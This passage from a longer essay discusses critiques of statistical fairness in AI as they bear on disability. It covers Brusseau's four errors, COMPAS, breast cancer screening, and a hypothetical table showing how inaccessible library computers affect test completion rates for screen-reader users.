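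The United Nations' Human Development Index is a precedent for a rough public measure. It draws on the capability approach and combines health, education and income into a single score. The index works for comparing countries, but a hiring platform would need much finer detail about individual applicants, which would raise privacy problems.

Lundgard thinks engineers have taken one principle from Rawls's theory about whole societies and applied it to products such as a messaging app. He doesn't conclude that Rawls was wrong. Rawls's defenders argue that his other principles, together with welfare programs, would deal with many of the cases that worry capability theorists.

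### Should researchers abandon statistical fairness?

Brusseau (2025), in *Four Bottomless Errors and the Collapse of Statistical Fairness*, wants researchers to give up the whole approach and delete what they have written. He defines fairness, following Aristotle, as treating equals equally and unequals in proportion to their inequality, and accuses statistical fairness of four errors:

1. It confuses fairness with equality, although decisions such as hiring exist to treat people differently.
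2. It builds each definition around one group's viewpoint and ignores everyone else's. A tool that avoids jailing people unnecessarily suits defendants, but future victims of crime might prefer the opposite bias.
3. It mistakes the effects of unequal proportions for bias.
4. It starts from groups such as men and women and then checks how a system treats them. Brusseau thinks fair decisions should create the groups, such as admitted and rejected students.

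His first point is partly right, and it supports disabled applicants. Fairness can require unequal treatment, such as giving a screen-reader user a different version of a test.

The third error is less convincing. Brusseau says that by ProPublica's reasoning about the crime-prediction tool COMPAS, computer science would also be unfair to men, because more men apply and so more are rejected. But ProPublica compared rates, not head counts. If 900 suitable men and 100 suitable women apply and an employer wrongly rejects 10% of each group, it rejects 90 men and 10 women, but the rates are equal, so there is no gap by ProPublica's method. Brusseau is right that unequal reoffending rates make the COMPAS gap hard to interpret, but a difference in group size doesn't produce that gap.

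His example of breast cancer screening is better. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so a screening tool will produce more false alarms for them. To equalize the rates without missing more women's cancers, doctors would have to misdiagnose healthy men on purpose. That absurd result is a good reason not to equalize false alarms there. Other comparisons between groups may still be useful. For example, a hospital could check whether a predicted risk of 20% means the same for a woman as for a man.

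Brusseau doesn't discuss disability, and some of his premises would make many disabled people's complaints harder to state. He holds that fairness is about process, not outcomes, that it concerns individuals before society, and that it doesn't start from predefined groups. He says an algorithm that is always wrong can be perfectly fair if it is consistent. The time penalty in the hiring example applies to everyone in the same way, so on his view the screen-reader user has a complaint only if using a screen reader counts as a relevant inequality, which Aristotle's formula doesn't settle.

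His alternative is to compare every individual with every other and look for inconsistencies. For 1,000 applicants that means 499,500 pairs, which a computer could handle easily. But someone would still have to decide which applicants are alike.

Bennett and Keyes, Hoffmann, and Lundgard all complain that fairness tests cover too little of society. Brusseau wants to start from individuals and let a just society follow. Anyone who agrees with the others' complaint therefore has good reason to reject his solution, even if they also dislike putting the mathematics before the ethics.

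### What a measured gap can prove

Bennett and Keyes don't go as far as Brusseau. They call it "highly dangerous" to put fairness at the center of discussions about disability and AI, but they grant that applying it is better than doing nothing. They also rely on the kind of evidence that fairness tests produce. Their account of gatekeeping in autism cites differences in diagnosis by gender and ethnicity, which are found by comparing groups. These comparisons help to show whom psychiatrists' power excludes, though they don't explain why psychiatrists have so much of it.

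Binns and Kirkham cite Hoffmann as well as Bennett and Keyes, but still see a meaningful role for fairness methods in at least some cases. They set three conditions: enough data on disabled people, adequate privacy protection, and other structural measures alongside the fairness methods. The first two are hard to meet together for rare disabilities. The third means a company can't offer a corrected model as a substitute for an accessible workplace.

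Several recent works also support keeping the tests but expecting less of them. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that algorithmic fairness is necessary but not sufficient for just AI, since numbers don't easily capture humiliation or stigma. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) argues that audits should account properly for uncertainty and examine a system's inputs and mechanisms as well as its outputs. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) is more skeptical. It agrees with earlier critics that equal error rates don't ensure equal justice in an unjust society, and it doesn't claim that fairness metrics reveal structural injustice.

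Metrics could reveal more injustice if testers recorded more about people's surroundings. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring conditions that many people share, such as school funding or access to healthcare, as well as attributes such as race. A zip code doesn't qualify on its own, because people can improve the schools in it but not the zip code itself. The proposal answers the objection that statistics can't describe social structures. The paper's model of college admissions also suggests that remedies based only on people's attributes can create new structural injustices.

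The main examples concern race and geography, but the method would also suit disability. Suppose many people take an employer's online test at a public library, and only some libraries have computers with screen readers.

| Share of people who complete the test | Non-disabled | Screen-reader users |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with accessible library computers | 60% | 55% |
| Towns without them | 60% | 20% |

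An overall comparison would show only that screen-reader users complete the test less often. Splitting the figures by town suggests that most of the gap comes from the libraries, a problem the employer's software can't fix. The towns might differ in other ways, so a researcher would also check whether completion rose after a library installed screen-reader software.

The proposal fits disability awkwardly because it treats disability status as intrinsic to a person and separate from social conditions. On the social model, the missing software is part of what disables people in those towns. A tester could avoid choosing between these views by recording the impairment and the barrier separately and publishing the completion rate for each combination.
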